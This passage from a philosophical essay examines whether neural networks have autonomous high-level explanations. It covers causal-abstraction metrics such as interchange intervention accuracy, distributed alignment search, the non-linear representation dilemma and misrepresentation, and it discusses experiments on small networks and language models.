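They also offer measures that are less strict than the worst case. One averages the distance over contexts, and another gives the probability of an error above a chosen size. A third averages the distance over the low-level ways of producing each high-level intervention, weighted by how likely each way is, and then takes the largest of these averages. For example, someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but this gets little weight because a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do it. They point out that abstractions are often meant to leave out rare boundary cases.

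Geiger and colleagues put such measures into one general form, which has three ingredients:

- a function that compares the two high-level states, called Sim, which may measure either similarity or distance;
- a probability distribution over interventions, which represents the ones a researcher expects;
- a statistic, such as the average, which turns all the comparisons into a single number.

A researcher can then choose a cutoff for that number. If Sim is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't, the average is interchange intervention accuracy. If Sim is a distance, the maximum is the worst case.

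One of their examples is a high-level model that adds numbers only in multiples of ten. (The printed formula uses a remainder sign, but the intended operation must be rounding down, since the high-level variables can only be multiples of ten.) For 17 + 25, the low-level model gets 42, which rounds down to 40, while the high-level model rounds first and gets 10 + 20 = 30. If all last digits are equally likely, the two results differ by 10 in 45% of cases and agree in the rest, so the average distance is 4.5, the worst-case distance is 10, and the share of exact agreement is 55%. For someone adding numbers in the millions, an error of 10 is trivial and the 55% is a misleadingly low score.

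The choice of interventions matters as much as the choice of distance. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines networks that take images of digits and use one digit as a pointer to another. The intended abstraction classifies digits by their shape. Accuracy on new images of the usual kind couldn't show which features the networks used. When the tests included interventions that changed up to two variables, such as swapping or recolouring digits, the intended abstraction mispredicted 52% of them.

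### Average and worst case

The difference between the average and the worst case is extreme for the pair-comparing network, because it has only two answers. If a wrong answer counts as a distance of 1 and a right one as 0, the worst-case distance is 1 whenever a single exception exists. Raising the weight from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes exceptions about ten thousand times rarer but leaves the worst-case distance at 1.

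For a yes-or-no outcome, then, the worst-case measure doesn't measure degrees of fit, only whether the fit is exact, which was already the issue in step 1. A defender of degrees needs an average error or a probability of error, and both depend on a distribution of inputs. But someone who expects an adversary to choose the inputs has good reason to use the worst case anyway.

The measure that averages over ways of carrying out an intervention falls between these extremes. Suppose an experimenter intervenes only on B1 and B2 and produces mismatches with random gaps between 0 and 1. The worst high-level intervention is then to make both pairs mismatch, which has an expected error of 1/199. This measure is more informative than an average over all inputs because it locates the weak point of the circuit and gives the error rate there.

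### Fit and autonomy are different quantities

To see how fit and autonomy come apart, replace the weight 0.99 in the output formula with a number w from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

y = max(0, |S1 − S2| − w(S1 + S2)).

The calculation that follows is our own and doesn't come from the literature. As before, the circuit is right whenever at least one pair matches. If both pairs mismatch and S1 is the larger gap, the network answers "different" when S1 − S2 is greater than w(S1 + S2), which is the same as

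S2 / S1 < (1 − w)/(1 + w).

If the two gaps are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the ratio of the smaller to the larger is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. So the circuit is wrong in a fraction (1 − w)/(1 + w) of the cases with two mismatches.

Any rule that uses only B1 and B2 must give the same answer in every case with two mismatches, so the best such rule gives whichever answer is more common there. The last column of the table shows the circuit's interchange intervention accuracy if each pair matches half the time.

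| Weight w | Two-mismatch cases the circuit gets wrong | Two-mismatch cases the best rule gets wrong | Circuit's interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.87% |
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 91.7% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 79.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 75% |

As w falls, the circuit's fit gets steadily worse. The best rule also gets worse until w reaches 1/3, then improves. At w = 0 the network answers "same" if both pairs match and, with probability 1, "different" otherwise. The exceptions are mismatched pairs with exactly equal gaps, which have measure zero, like the exceptions in the gas example. So at w = 0 the circuit's fit is at its worst, but B1 and B2 screen off the sizes of the gaps almost perfectly.

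Robertson's probabilities give the same result. At w = 1/3, the probability of "same" given two mismatches is 0.5, and learning the exact gaps always changes it to 0 or 1, so the low-level detail matters as much as it can. At w = 0, the probability of "same" given two mismatches is already 0, and learning the gaps almost never changes it.

The two quantities differ because fit depends on both the variables and the rule that connects them, while conditional irrelevance depends only on the variables. At w = 0.1, the circuit is wrong in 82% of the cases with two mismatches. A better rule with the same variables would remove 64 percentage points of that error. The other 18 come from the split, and only they count against autonomy. The earlier distinction between wrong rules and splits therefore has a graded version. Researchers could estimate the error from splits in a trained network by counting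 how often runs with the same high-level values depart from their most common output.

Even perfect interchange intervention accuracy wouldn't settle how autonomous an explanation is. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that intermediate variables may still violate the requirements of causal abstraction when accuracy is 100%. It also notes that a high-level model usually leaves out many units. The score can't show whether a unit matters if no test varies it, and the paper says researchers should intervene on the omitted units to check that they don't influence the proposed computation.

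### What a score of 70% means

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an analysis is mostly successful if 70% of interchange interventions succeed under its alignment, or whether the high-level model could be completely misleading.

They ran into the problem with GPT-2 small, an early language model that they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The model learned to do this perfectly. They then tested hypotheses about what each layer stores, such as the sum of the first two numbers. In the middle layers, most of the hypotheses got intermediate scores. The hypothesis that the model stores the sum of all three numbers scored 100% at every layer, but they call it trivial because it reveals nothing about the steps of the addition. It shows that an explanation can explain very little and still be fully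 autonomous, since the individual numbers make no difference to the output once the total is fixed.

To interpret a score below 100%, we first need to know how well one could do by guessing. With two equally likely outputs, guessing is right half the time, so a score of 70% is only 40% of the way from guessing to perfection, because (70 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.4. With ten equally likely outputs, guessing scores 10%, and a score of 70% is two thirds of the way.

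It makes a bigger difference when one output is much more common than the other. The small network that computes "and", for which the correct algorithm scored 81.25%, outputs "true" after only two of the 32 interchange interventions. Someone who always predicted "false" would therefore be right in 30 of 32 cases, or 93.75%, and would beat the correct algorithm without knowing anything about the network. (This predictor would be wrong about the ordinary input with two true values, which the algorithm gets right.) Similarly, for the pair-comparing network at w = 0, always answering "different" would score 75%, the same as the circuit.

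It also matters where the failures are. At w = 0, they all occur in one of the four combinations of B1 and B2, the one where both pairs mismatch, so we can repair the circuit by changing one entry in its rule. Another network could also agree with the circuit 75% of the time but have its failures spread evenly over all four combinations, in a way that depends on the exact inputs. No rule that uses only B1 and B2 could do better than 75% on that network, because they never fully determine the answer.

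*Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a real case of concentrated failures. It trained GPT-2 small to work out whether "(o1 and o2) or o3" is true, where o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time. It then tested the hypothesis that a certain place in the seventh layer holds the final answer, which scored about 78%. Next, it sorted the inputs into two groups within which exchanges nearly always succeed. In one group, o1 and o2 were both true. In the other they were not, so the final answer was the value of o3. The place in the seventh layer seemed to hold only o3.

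Suppose the place holds only o3. If o3 is true in the source input, the network and the hypothesis both give "true". If it is false, the network's answer depends on whether o1 and o2 are both true in the base input, while the hypothesis's answer depends on whether they are both true in the source. These answers agree in 10 of 16 cases, so the expected score is 1/2 + 1/2 × 10/16, or about 81%, close to the observed 78%.

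Here the answer to Pîslar and colleagues' question is a bit of both. The hypothesis is wrong about what the place holds, but it works for three quarters of the inputs because o3 and the final answer are the same for them. We could not have learned this from the 78% figure.

### Where to draw the line

A critic may object that a graded notion of autonomy is too vague to be useful. If 99.87% counts as autonomous enough and 50% doesn't, there should be a threshold between them, and nobody has said where it is.

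Many useful concepts have no sharp threshold, and the critic needs one too. To get from "less than fully autonomous" to "not autonomous", the critic has to set the threshold at 100%, which is the point in dispute. But a defender who says that an algorithm *is* autonomous also needs a threshold, and without one can only say that one algorithm is more autonomous than another.

As Robertson's smoking example showed, how good an approximation has to be depends on what people want to do with it. This is sensible, but it means that whether an explanation is autonomous enough depends on someone's purposes, even if the degree of autonomy is an objective fact given a distribution of inputs.

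Thresholds can depend on our purposes without all being equally good. Pîslar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical formulas, and tested hypotheses from two different ways of solving the task. When they required perfect accuracy, the single hypotheses they discuss covered about half of the inputs or fewer. At 80%, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, so that threshold doesn't help us choose between them. Because "true" and "false" are equally common in this task, 80% is only 60% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy.

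A threshold of 100% has the opposite problem. Some early work looked for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction holds perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues found this too rigid because one failed exchange counts as total failure. *Bucketing the Good Apples* requires 98% of the pairs in a group to be interchangeable, so that a few failures don't break up an otherwise coherent group.

The scale also has a natural bottom. Woodward says that a high-level theory is explanatorily inadequate for an outcome if even approximate conditional irrelevance fails. At w = 1/3, knowing that both pairs mismatch leaves a 50% chance of each answer from the network. The circuit should not count as an autonomous explanation of those answers, wherever we draw the line for autonomy. Since the circuit still scores 87.5% at that weight, we should not draw that line using a threshold for the raw score.

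### Whether a particular case has an explanation

Another objection is that a degree of autonomy describes a whole collection of cases, but people usually want to explain a single one. An algorithm that is right about 99.87% of exchanges may not explain the particular exchange we are asking about.

We can't answer this with the overall percentage, but a more specific one can help. For the pair-comparing network with w = 0.99, we should state the degree separately for each combination of B1 and B2. The answer is in doubt only when both pairs are mismatched, and it is then "same" with probability 198/199. That explains why we should expect "same" for an input such as (0, 1, 0, 1), but not why this input isn't one of the exceptions. It doesn't explain the answer to (0, 200, 0, 1) at all.

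Whether a researcher can tell in advance if low-level detail matters in a given case depends on the kind of relaxation. If the detail is irrelevant throughout some interval, the researcher only has to check that the case lies inside it. If the detail is irrelevant only for "most" values, the researcher has no such check and knows only how often it is irrelevant.

For trained networks, *Bucketing the Good Apples* replaces an overall success rate with something closer to a range of inputs on which a hypothesis holds. In one experiment, Google's language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is given ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs were interchangeable, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements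 and the last one, and badly for those in the middle. A simple classifier that used only the position could therefore sort new inputs into reliable and unreliable ones. Among the inputs it marked as reliable, interchange intervention accuracy was 90%.

However, finding a group of inputs on which a hypothesis is reliable isn't always useful. Another experiment tested the hypothesis that part of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, stores the language spoken in a city. Accuracy was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. These high accuracies are weak support for the hypothesis, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another isn't supposed to change anything. The high-level variable is constant within each group, so it can't meet Woodward's condition that it be relevant to the outcome.

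The classifier results also partly support the critic. In the experiment with ten statements, a second classifier used features of the model's internal activity instead of position in the list, and accuracy among the inputs it marked as reliable rose from 90% to 98%. Position is a high-level fact that anyone can state without examining the network, while the internal features are low-level detail. So the hypothesis can explain many of the answers in its own terms, but researchers still had to look inside the network to identify those answers most accurately.

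## Reply: a poor fit counts against only one abstraction

An interchange test compares a network with one algorithm under one alignment, which is a way of matching the algorithm to parts of the network. If some exchanges fail, that algorithm doesn't fit the network exactly under that alignment. To say that the network has no autonomous high-level explanation is to claim that every suitable algorithm fails under every suitable alignment, and one failure doesn't establish that.

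Defenders of high-level explanation can therefore respond to a failed test by looking for the same algorithm elsewhere in the network or by looking for a better algorithm. Both approaches have worked on trained networks. But if defenders can always try again, it is hard to see what could count against their view.

### Changing the alignment

The alignments described so far match each variable of an algorithm with its own group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a very small network why this can mislead. Like the network in the earlier example, it computes "and" with two hidden units. Here they compute

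h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2

h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2.

The network adds h1 and h2, subtracts 1.8, and outputs true if the result is above 0. Its output is correct for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm is the same as before, with V1 and V2 as copies of the two inputs.

Suppose a researcher aligns V1 with h1 and V2 with h2. The researcher then exchanges V1, with (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. Both variables are now true in the algorithm, so it outputs true. In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, and subtracting 1.8 leaves −0.26, so the network outputs false. Two of the 32 possible exchanges fail. Both belong to a split, because V1 and V2 are also both true on the ordinary input (true, true), where the network outputs true.

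But h1 and h2 are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we treat (h1, h2) as a point on a plane and rotate the axes by the same angle, the point's new coordinates are x1 and x2. An experimenter can exchange the first of these coordinates instead of h1, then convert back to h1 and h2. In the same example, this gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the network outputs true, as the algorithm predicts. With these axes, every exchange succeeds. Geiger and colleagues call the earlier negative verdict "spurious" because it depended on an arbitrary choice of axes.

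The critic's argument against autonomy relies on splits. If locating the same variables differently removes a split, the detail was relevant only because the researcher had located the variables badly.

In a trained network with many units, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that the 2023 paper introduces, finds one automatically:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many of the rotated coordinates to reserve for each variable.
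2. The program runs the network on a base and a source, rotates both hidden states, copies the reserved coordinates from the source into the base, rotates back, and lets the network finish its run.
3. It compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction for the same exchange.
4. It adjusts the rotation slightly to make the predicted output more likely, then repeats the process with other inputs.

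The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on the pair-comparing task. Each object was a list of four random numbers, and in the smaller version each layer had 16 units. The network solved the task perfectly, even for objects it had never seen. The researchers then searched the first hidden layer for groups of single units that could play the roles of B1 and B2. The best grouping they found had an interchange intervention accuracy of 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The grouping closest to the learned rotation reached 73%, and the rotation itself reached 100%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to learn the rotation. Still, anyone who had tested only single units would have concluded that the circuit barely described this network.

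A perfect score under a new alignment can also make an algorithm seem more accurate than it is. The same paper studies the language model BERT on pairs of sentences such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The first sentence entails the second because a taxi is a kind of car. One variable in the algorithm records whether one word entails the other, and the method located it with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation divided that location almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The model was storing the two words there and had not necessarily computed how they were related. The same check on the equality network scored about 50%, so B1 seems to record whether the objects match, not which objects they are.

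### Changing the algorithm

If the hand-built network accepts any real numbers, no alignment makes the circuit an exact abstraction of it. On the ordinary input (0, 200, 0, 1), the network outputs "different" and the circuit outputs "same". They disagree without any exchange, so it doesn't matter where in the network a researcher locates B1 and B2.

The model with gap sizes, which replaces B1 and B2 with S1 and S2, does fit. It can use the network's own formula for y, because the later parts of the network depend on the first hidden layer only through these two gaps. The alignment maps the first two hidden units to S1 and the other two to S2, adding the values in each pair. With this alignment, the model matches the network on every real input and after every interchange intervention. It also covers the state (5, 5), which the circuit's alignment had to exclude, because both the model and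 the network treat that state as a gap of 10.

The gap-size model is still simpler than the network, with seven variables instead of thirteen. Once the gaps are fixed, nothing the model leaves out affects the output, so it satisfies Woodward's condition for all real inputs. Step 4 of the critic's argument therefore doesn't follow from step 3, because another high-level model can describe the exceptions that the circuit can't.

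The repair makes the model more detailed, because B1 has two values and S1 has infinitely many. A coarser variable, such as one with the values "no gap", "small gap" and "large gap", would not be exact. Compare first gaps of 1 and 1.01 when the second gap is 200. The ratio is 200 in one case and about 198 in the other, so the network outputs "different" for the first and "same" for the second. A similar test separates any two gaps, however close they are. Any exact model with one variable for each pair must therefore give every gap a different value, and the gap-size model is the coarsest one that does.

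The reply also doesn't defend the explanation that the critic attacked. Someone who claimed that the circuit itself was fully autonomous on all real inputs was wrong, even if there is a better model. The reply defends only the claim that the network has *some* autonomous explanation above the level of its units.

### Combining several simple algorithms

Researchers have no short formula for a large trained network that would let them derive a better model. Pîslar and colleagues propose building a better model by combining simple algorithms that each fit the network on only some inputs.

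Their addition experiment shows why this might help. In the first four of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, the researchers could locate each of the three numbers separately. By the eleventh, only the total remained. In between, the most accurate hypothesis about partial sums was that the model had added the first two numbers. This makes sense because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at the second number it has access to the first but not the third. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs, so no single algorithm could describe it perfectly.

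A combined model assigns each input to one of several algorithms, and only that algorithm's intermediate variables have values. In the paper's example, the model adds three numbers. It starts by adding the first two when the first number is at most 3, starts by adding the last two when that number is from 4 to 6, and adds all three at once when that number is larger.

To match inputs to algorithms, the researchers first test every pair of inputs under each algorithm, using each input once as the base and once as the source. A pair scores 1 if both exchanges succeed, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does. For each algorithm, they then rank the inputs by how well each scores with the others and add them to a group one at a time, as long as the group's average score stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs.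 Any inputs left at the end go to a trivial algorithm that computes the answer in one step.

Pîslar and colleagues call the threshold the *faithfulness* of the hypothesis and the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial algorithm its *strength*. There is a trade-off between the two. If every input is assigned to the trivial algorithm, the hypothesis is perfectly faithful but has no strength, because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. If every input is assigned to one informative algorithm, the hypothesis has full strength, but some exchanges usually fail.

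For addition, which had 1,000 possible inputs, the researchers examined the seventh layer. At thresholds from 90% to 100%, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than the individual algorithms in them. One successful combination joined the hypothesis that the layer stores the third number with the hypothesis that it stores the sum of the last two numbers. The combination of all the algorithms did best.

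The logic task gives clearer numbers. Each formula has two truth values joined by "and" or "or", with an optional "not" before each value and before the whole expression, which makes 64 formulas. One can solve a formula from the inside out, or first move the outer "not" inside the brackets, so that "not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B". The researchers tested variables from both methods on the tenth layer. With no failed exchanges allowed, one combination covered 75% of the formulas (48), compared with half or fewer for the single algorithms, and another covered 88% (about 56). Under the second combination, the layer stores whether a "not" precedes the first value for some formulas, and for others it stores the first value after both the inner and outer "not" have been applied.

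The improvement is real, but the procedure may overstate it. It compares inputs only with others in the same group, so it doesn't test exchanges between groups. It also uses the same exchanges to form the groups and to score them. A group with only one input has no exchanges between different inputs that could fail. Enough algorithms with small enough groups would therefore guarantee perfect coverage, though two algorithms for 56 formulas are far from that extreme.

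A more serious problem for the defender is that the procedure produces a list of inputs without explaining why the network treats them differently. Researchers can compile the list only by testing the network's internal states, although it includes no units or weights and so isn't a low-level correction in the most obvious sense. They also can't use it to determine which algorithm applies to an input that isn't on it. The gap-size model avoids this problem because one formula covers every case.

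### Whether the reply can ever fail

A critic may object that the reply makes high-level explanation immune to evidence, because whenever a test fails, the defender can say that the right algorithm or alignment has not been found yet.

Every network has an exact abstraction, but for uninteresting reasons. Every network is an exact abstraction of itself if we match each unit with itself, and the trivial one-step algorithm fits any network whose outputs it reproduces. The defender therefore needs a high-level model that is simpler than the network and also makes some claim about what happens between input and output.

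Even this isn't enough if there are no limits on alignments. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. A rotation is a linear map, which means that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The theorem allows any reversible map of a layer's states, however complicated. It concerns interventions that copy values from other runs, as interchange interventions do, and it makes five assumptions:

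1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same state.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some state that would lead to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with units in the right order for its variables and at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm's.

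The proof constructs the alignment one layer at a time. Because a layer's state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the value of any variable in the algorithm and put it in its own coordinate. The remaining coordinates carry the other information that later steps need. After an exchange, the map converts the new coordinates back into a state from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. In effect, the alignment carries out the algorithm and then puts the network in a state that produces the right output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

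The theorem is a serious problem for the reply because exact abstraction implies conditional irrelevance for the interventions that the alignment covers, even when the alignment is contrived. If any reversible map is acceptable, every algorithm that solves the task satisfies this part of Woodward's definition for every network that meets the theorem's assumptions, and we learn almost nothing about a network by calling an explanation of it autonomous.

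### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the circuit fits the hand-built network on real inputs. The two sometimes give different answers on ordinary inputs, which violates the fifth assumption.

The second assumption fails for this network even on binary inputs, so it is possible to refute an algorithm under every alignment at once. Suppose an algorithm copies the first input into a variable V and later compares V with the second input. Let the base be (0, 0, 0, 0) and the source be (1, 1, 0, 0). Replacing the base's value of V with the source's gives the algorithm a first pair of 1 and 0, which doesn't match, while the second pair does, so it outputs "different". In the network, every hidden unit is at 0 on both inputs, because both pairs match in each. The network therefore still answers "same" after any part of the hidden state is copied from one run to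 the other. No alignment of V with the hidden layers, linear or otherwise, can make this algorithm fit.

The network has discarded the information the algorithm needs. Such refutations may be harder to find in large language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer, the type of network behind these models, almost surely preserves all information about its input if rounding is ignored. They also cite evidence that this is approximately true in practice.

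### High scores on networks that know nothing

A proof that an alignment exists doesn't mean anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible alignments, using reversible neural networks in place of rotations, and tested them on the equality task. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply by the third layer of a trained network, much as the 2023 paper found. With the flexible alignments, the circuit fit almost perfectly in every layer. The conclusion that the variables are easy to find only in the early layers therefore depends on using rotations.

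They also tested networks with random weights, which have not learned the task. The most flexible alignments still reached an accuracy of over 80%, so the circuit's score in this case doesn't reflect a solution that the network has learned.

The result was more striking for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm's only intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. Flexible alignments gave perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size, although only the larger models learn the task with training. For the 410-million-parameter model, rotations approached perfect accuracy only at the end of training.

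In a separate test, the learned alignment failed on names that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had partly memorized the training examples.

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a new version of an old problem. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept much of the result. An exact alignment gives an experimenter complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms, which is all that implementing the algorithm requires on a minimal interventionist view. But they think a network can implement an algorithm in this sense without the algorithm explaining much about it.

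They also point out that such alignments are contrived and can be very hard to learn. This is true of one algorithm in the equality experiments, which stores the identity of the first object. Its accuracy stayed near 50% even with flexible alignments. But the other two reached nearly perfect scores, so difficulty of learning won't reliably exclude contrived alignments.

If Geiger and colleagues are right that a network can easily qualify as implementing a high-level model, autonomy must require more than the existence of an exact abstraction. A defender who uses this reply has to specify which alignments count before running the tests.

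### Which alignments to allow

Allowing only groups of single units would be too strict, since it would have hidden the circuit in the trained equality network, but allowing any map is too permissive. Many researchers settle on linear maps, and Geiger and colleagues cite work that uses them to locate variables in arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment analysis and game playing. One reason to expect linear representations is that later parts of a network can easily read them.

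Some networks store information in ways that a linear alignment can't capture. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. They found that the direction of a vector encoded which symbol it was, and the vector's order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. If the same symbol appears in two positions, its two vectors lie along one line, and no linear map can separate them. A researcher who allowed only linear alignments would wrongly conclude that these networks don't store the sequence in an orderly way.

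It is less clear whether the same thing happens in large language models. Sutter and colleagues count the days of the week as a non-linear example because some models arrange them in a circle. Geiger and colleagues discuss the same research but say there is no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. The disagreement is partly about what "non-linear" means. A circle lies in a flat plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane, but no single direction within it records the day.

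Without the restriction to linear maps, there is no principled way to balance an alignment's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend deciding case by case. For the Pythia model, they lean towards linear alignments because the accuracy of those alignments rises with the model's performance, but they can't formally justify this preference.

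A control experiment helps even without a general rule. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on random networks. In small networks, no rotation could raise accuracy above chance, and accuracy rose only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. So when a rotation gives 100% on a small trained network and about 50% on a random one, the difference must come from training. A high score on a trained network is much weaker evidence if the alignment is flexible enough to score over 80% on a random network of similar size.

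Linear alignments can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a set of directions in a network can produce the expected output by activating a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the intended variable. Other researchers replied that some of these "illusions" may be artefacts of the evaluation.

### When several algorithms fit

Even when alignments are restricted, more than one algorithm may fit a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues that Sutter and colleagues cite, found that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

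Two high-level models can fit the same network without conflicting. On binary inputs, the circuit and the gap-size model both fit the hand-built network exactly, and B1 records whether S1 is 0. The two models describe the same process in different detail. By contrast, an algorithm that adds the first two of three numbers and then the third conflicts with one that adds the last two first.

Geiger and colleagues give an example of rivalry that uses the circuit itself. In their example, a second circuit has two intermediate variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Neither variable separately records whether the second pair matches, but this can be recovered because the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. The second circuit implements the original one under an alignment that defines B2 in this way.

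The drawback becomes clear when an experimenter intervenes. To set B1 to 0 while leaving B2 alone, the experimenter must hold D1 at 0 and also replace D2's mechanism with one that ignores the first pair. Many people would say that the second circuit doesn't really use the original algorithm. Restricting alignments to linear ones supports this view, since no weighted sum of D1 and D2 has one value whenever the two are equal and another whenever they differ.

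Non-uniqueness matters less for autonomy than for claims about how a network works. Woodward's definition allows two different sets of variables to each make the remaining low-level detail irrelevant. But if rival algorithms fit equally well, researchers can't determine from the fit alone which one the network uses. They need another reason to prefer one, such as a simpler alignment.

### What repeated failure shows

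Once a defender has fixed a class of algorithms and alignments, the claim that one of them is exact can be false, and a critic can sometimes prove that it is. For example, a model of the hand-built network with one variable for each pair and finitely many values for each variable cannot be exact on all real inputs, because there are infinitely many gaps to distinguish. This rules out the circuit and every other model of that form without testing each one.

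For trained networks, the evidence usually comes from searches, and a search can fail even if there is something to find. For example, the algorithm that stores the first object's identity scored near 50% under every type of alignment. But further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggested that the trained network did retain the object's identity and that their flexible alignments weren't powerful enough to use it. A string of failures is stronger evidence if the search method has succeeded on similar networks where researchers already knew the answer.

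Even if researchers find exact abstractions, the critic is right in substance if every one of them has nearly as many variables as the network, or needs an alignment as complicated as the algorithm it is supposed to reveal. None of these abstractions would let anyone ignore the low-level detail.

Research on arithmetic in language models shows how hard it is to know when that point has come. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argued that the models they studied use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single general method or simple memorization. In their account, many units each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as a result in a certain range, and make the corresponding answers more likely. If they are right, a search for one compact algorithm would keep failing, but a long, untidy collection of these rules would still be a high-level explanation,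 because the patterns are facts about numbers.

Other researchers kept looking for a more unified account. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that language models represent numbers along a helix. This may be compatible with the bag of heuristics, since units that respond to ranges and other simple patterns could be responding to positions on the helix. But a researcher who took the bag of heuristics as proof that no more general structure existed would have had no reason to look for the helix.

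## Whether a simpler, inexact model can explain better than an exact one

Researchers can sometimes make a model fit a network exactly by copying the network's errors into it, without improving their theory of the network. If accuracy were all that mattered, the revised model would be a better explanation than the original.

Geiger and colleagues raise this problem in their paper on computational explanation. They imagine a network that the pair-comparing circuit describes almost perfectly. For one pair of objects that differ, the network enters the state it normally enters when the objects match, and then gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents the two objects as the same. But a second circuit, whose rule for B2 differs only for that pair, reproduces the mistake. By their definition, the network implements the second circuit and, strictly speaking, not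 the first.

The pair-comparing network as described so far doesn't make this kind of error. Even on (0, 200, 0, 1), its hidden units correctly register two mismatches. But a small change produces the error. Suppose each unit in the first hidden layer subtracts an extra 0.01, so that gaps of 0.01 or less register as 0. Suppose also that every gap in the inputs is 0, 0.005 or between 1 and 2, which keeps the ratio of the registered gaps far below 199. On the input (0, 1, 0, 0.005), the first pair's gap registers as 0.99 and the second's as 0. The output is y = 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the network's answer is "different". The right answer is "same", because both pairs mismatch.

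The original circuit gets this case wrong. A rival circuit, in which B1 and B2 record whether two numbers are within 0.01 of each other, fits the network exactly on these inputs. Under the original circuit, the network mistakes 0 and 0.005 for equal numbers, whereas under the rival it correctly detects that they are close.

Geiger and colleagues suggest three possible reasons to prefer the original, simpler model. Some process may correct the network toward it, its simplicity may help it predict better, and the idea of misrepresentation may depend on it. They don't claim that any of these reasons is conclusive.

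### Correction toward a standard

If a larger system treats the network's wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them, the original circuit could be the ideal the network is moving toward. Geiger and colleagues cite Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, for this idea. On many theories, a mental state gets its content from the past, through evolution or learning. Buckner looks forward instead, to the capacities an agent uses to evaluate and reshape its own representations.

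The modified network has no such capacities. Its weights are fixed, and nothing in it reacts to a wrong answer. A network in training comes closer, because the training program compares each answer with a label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. But people chose the labels, and if they had labelled numbers within 0.01 of each other as matching, the same program would have moved the network toward the rival circuit. If the training data had contained no gaps of 0.005, the program wouldn't have favoured either circuit.

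Training on answers also doesn't favour the circuit's intermediate steps, because a lookup table that gave the right answers would have no errors to correct. Researchers can train a network to match an algorithm's internal steps, as Geiger's group did with the small "and" network, but then the researchers are supplying the algorithm.

So in these cases the standard comes from us, not the network. It is still useful for explaining why the network gave the *wrong* answer, because that question already assumes the task, and the original circuit shows where the network departs from the task. If the question is only why the network answered "different", with no standard mentioned, the rival circuit explains it better. The appeal to correction would be stronger for a system that checked its own answers and revised how it reached them.

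### Misrepresentation

Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for a state to represent a property in a task: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. They argue that, for intermediate states, the last condition seems to require prioritizing some abstractions over others that may be more accurate. If we always switched to the model that fits best, every apparent mistake would become a correct representation of something else.

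This doesn't quite follow, because misrepresentation is also possible in the rival circuit. An experimenter could set the rival's B2 to the value for "not close" while the two numbers were equal, and B2 would then be wrong. Geiger and colleagues use the same kind of intervention to show that the original B2 can misrepresent. The rival rules out misrepresentation only on ordinary runs.

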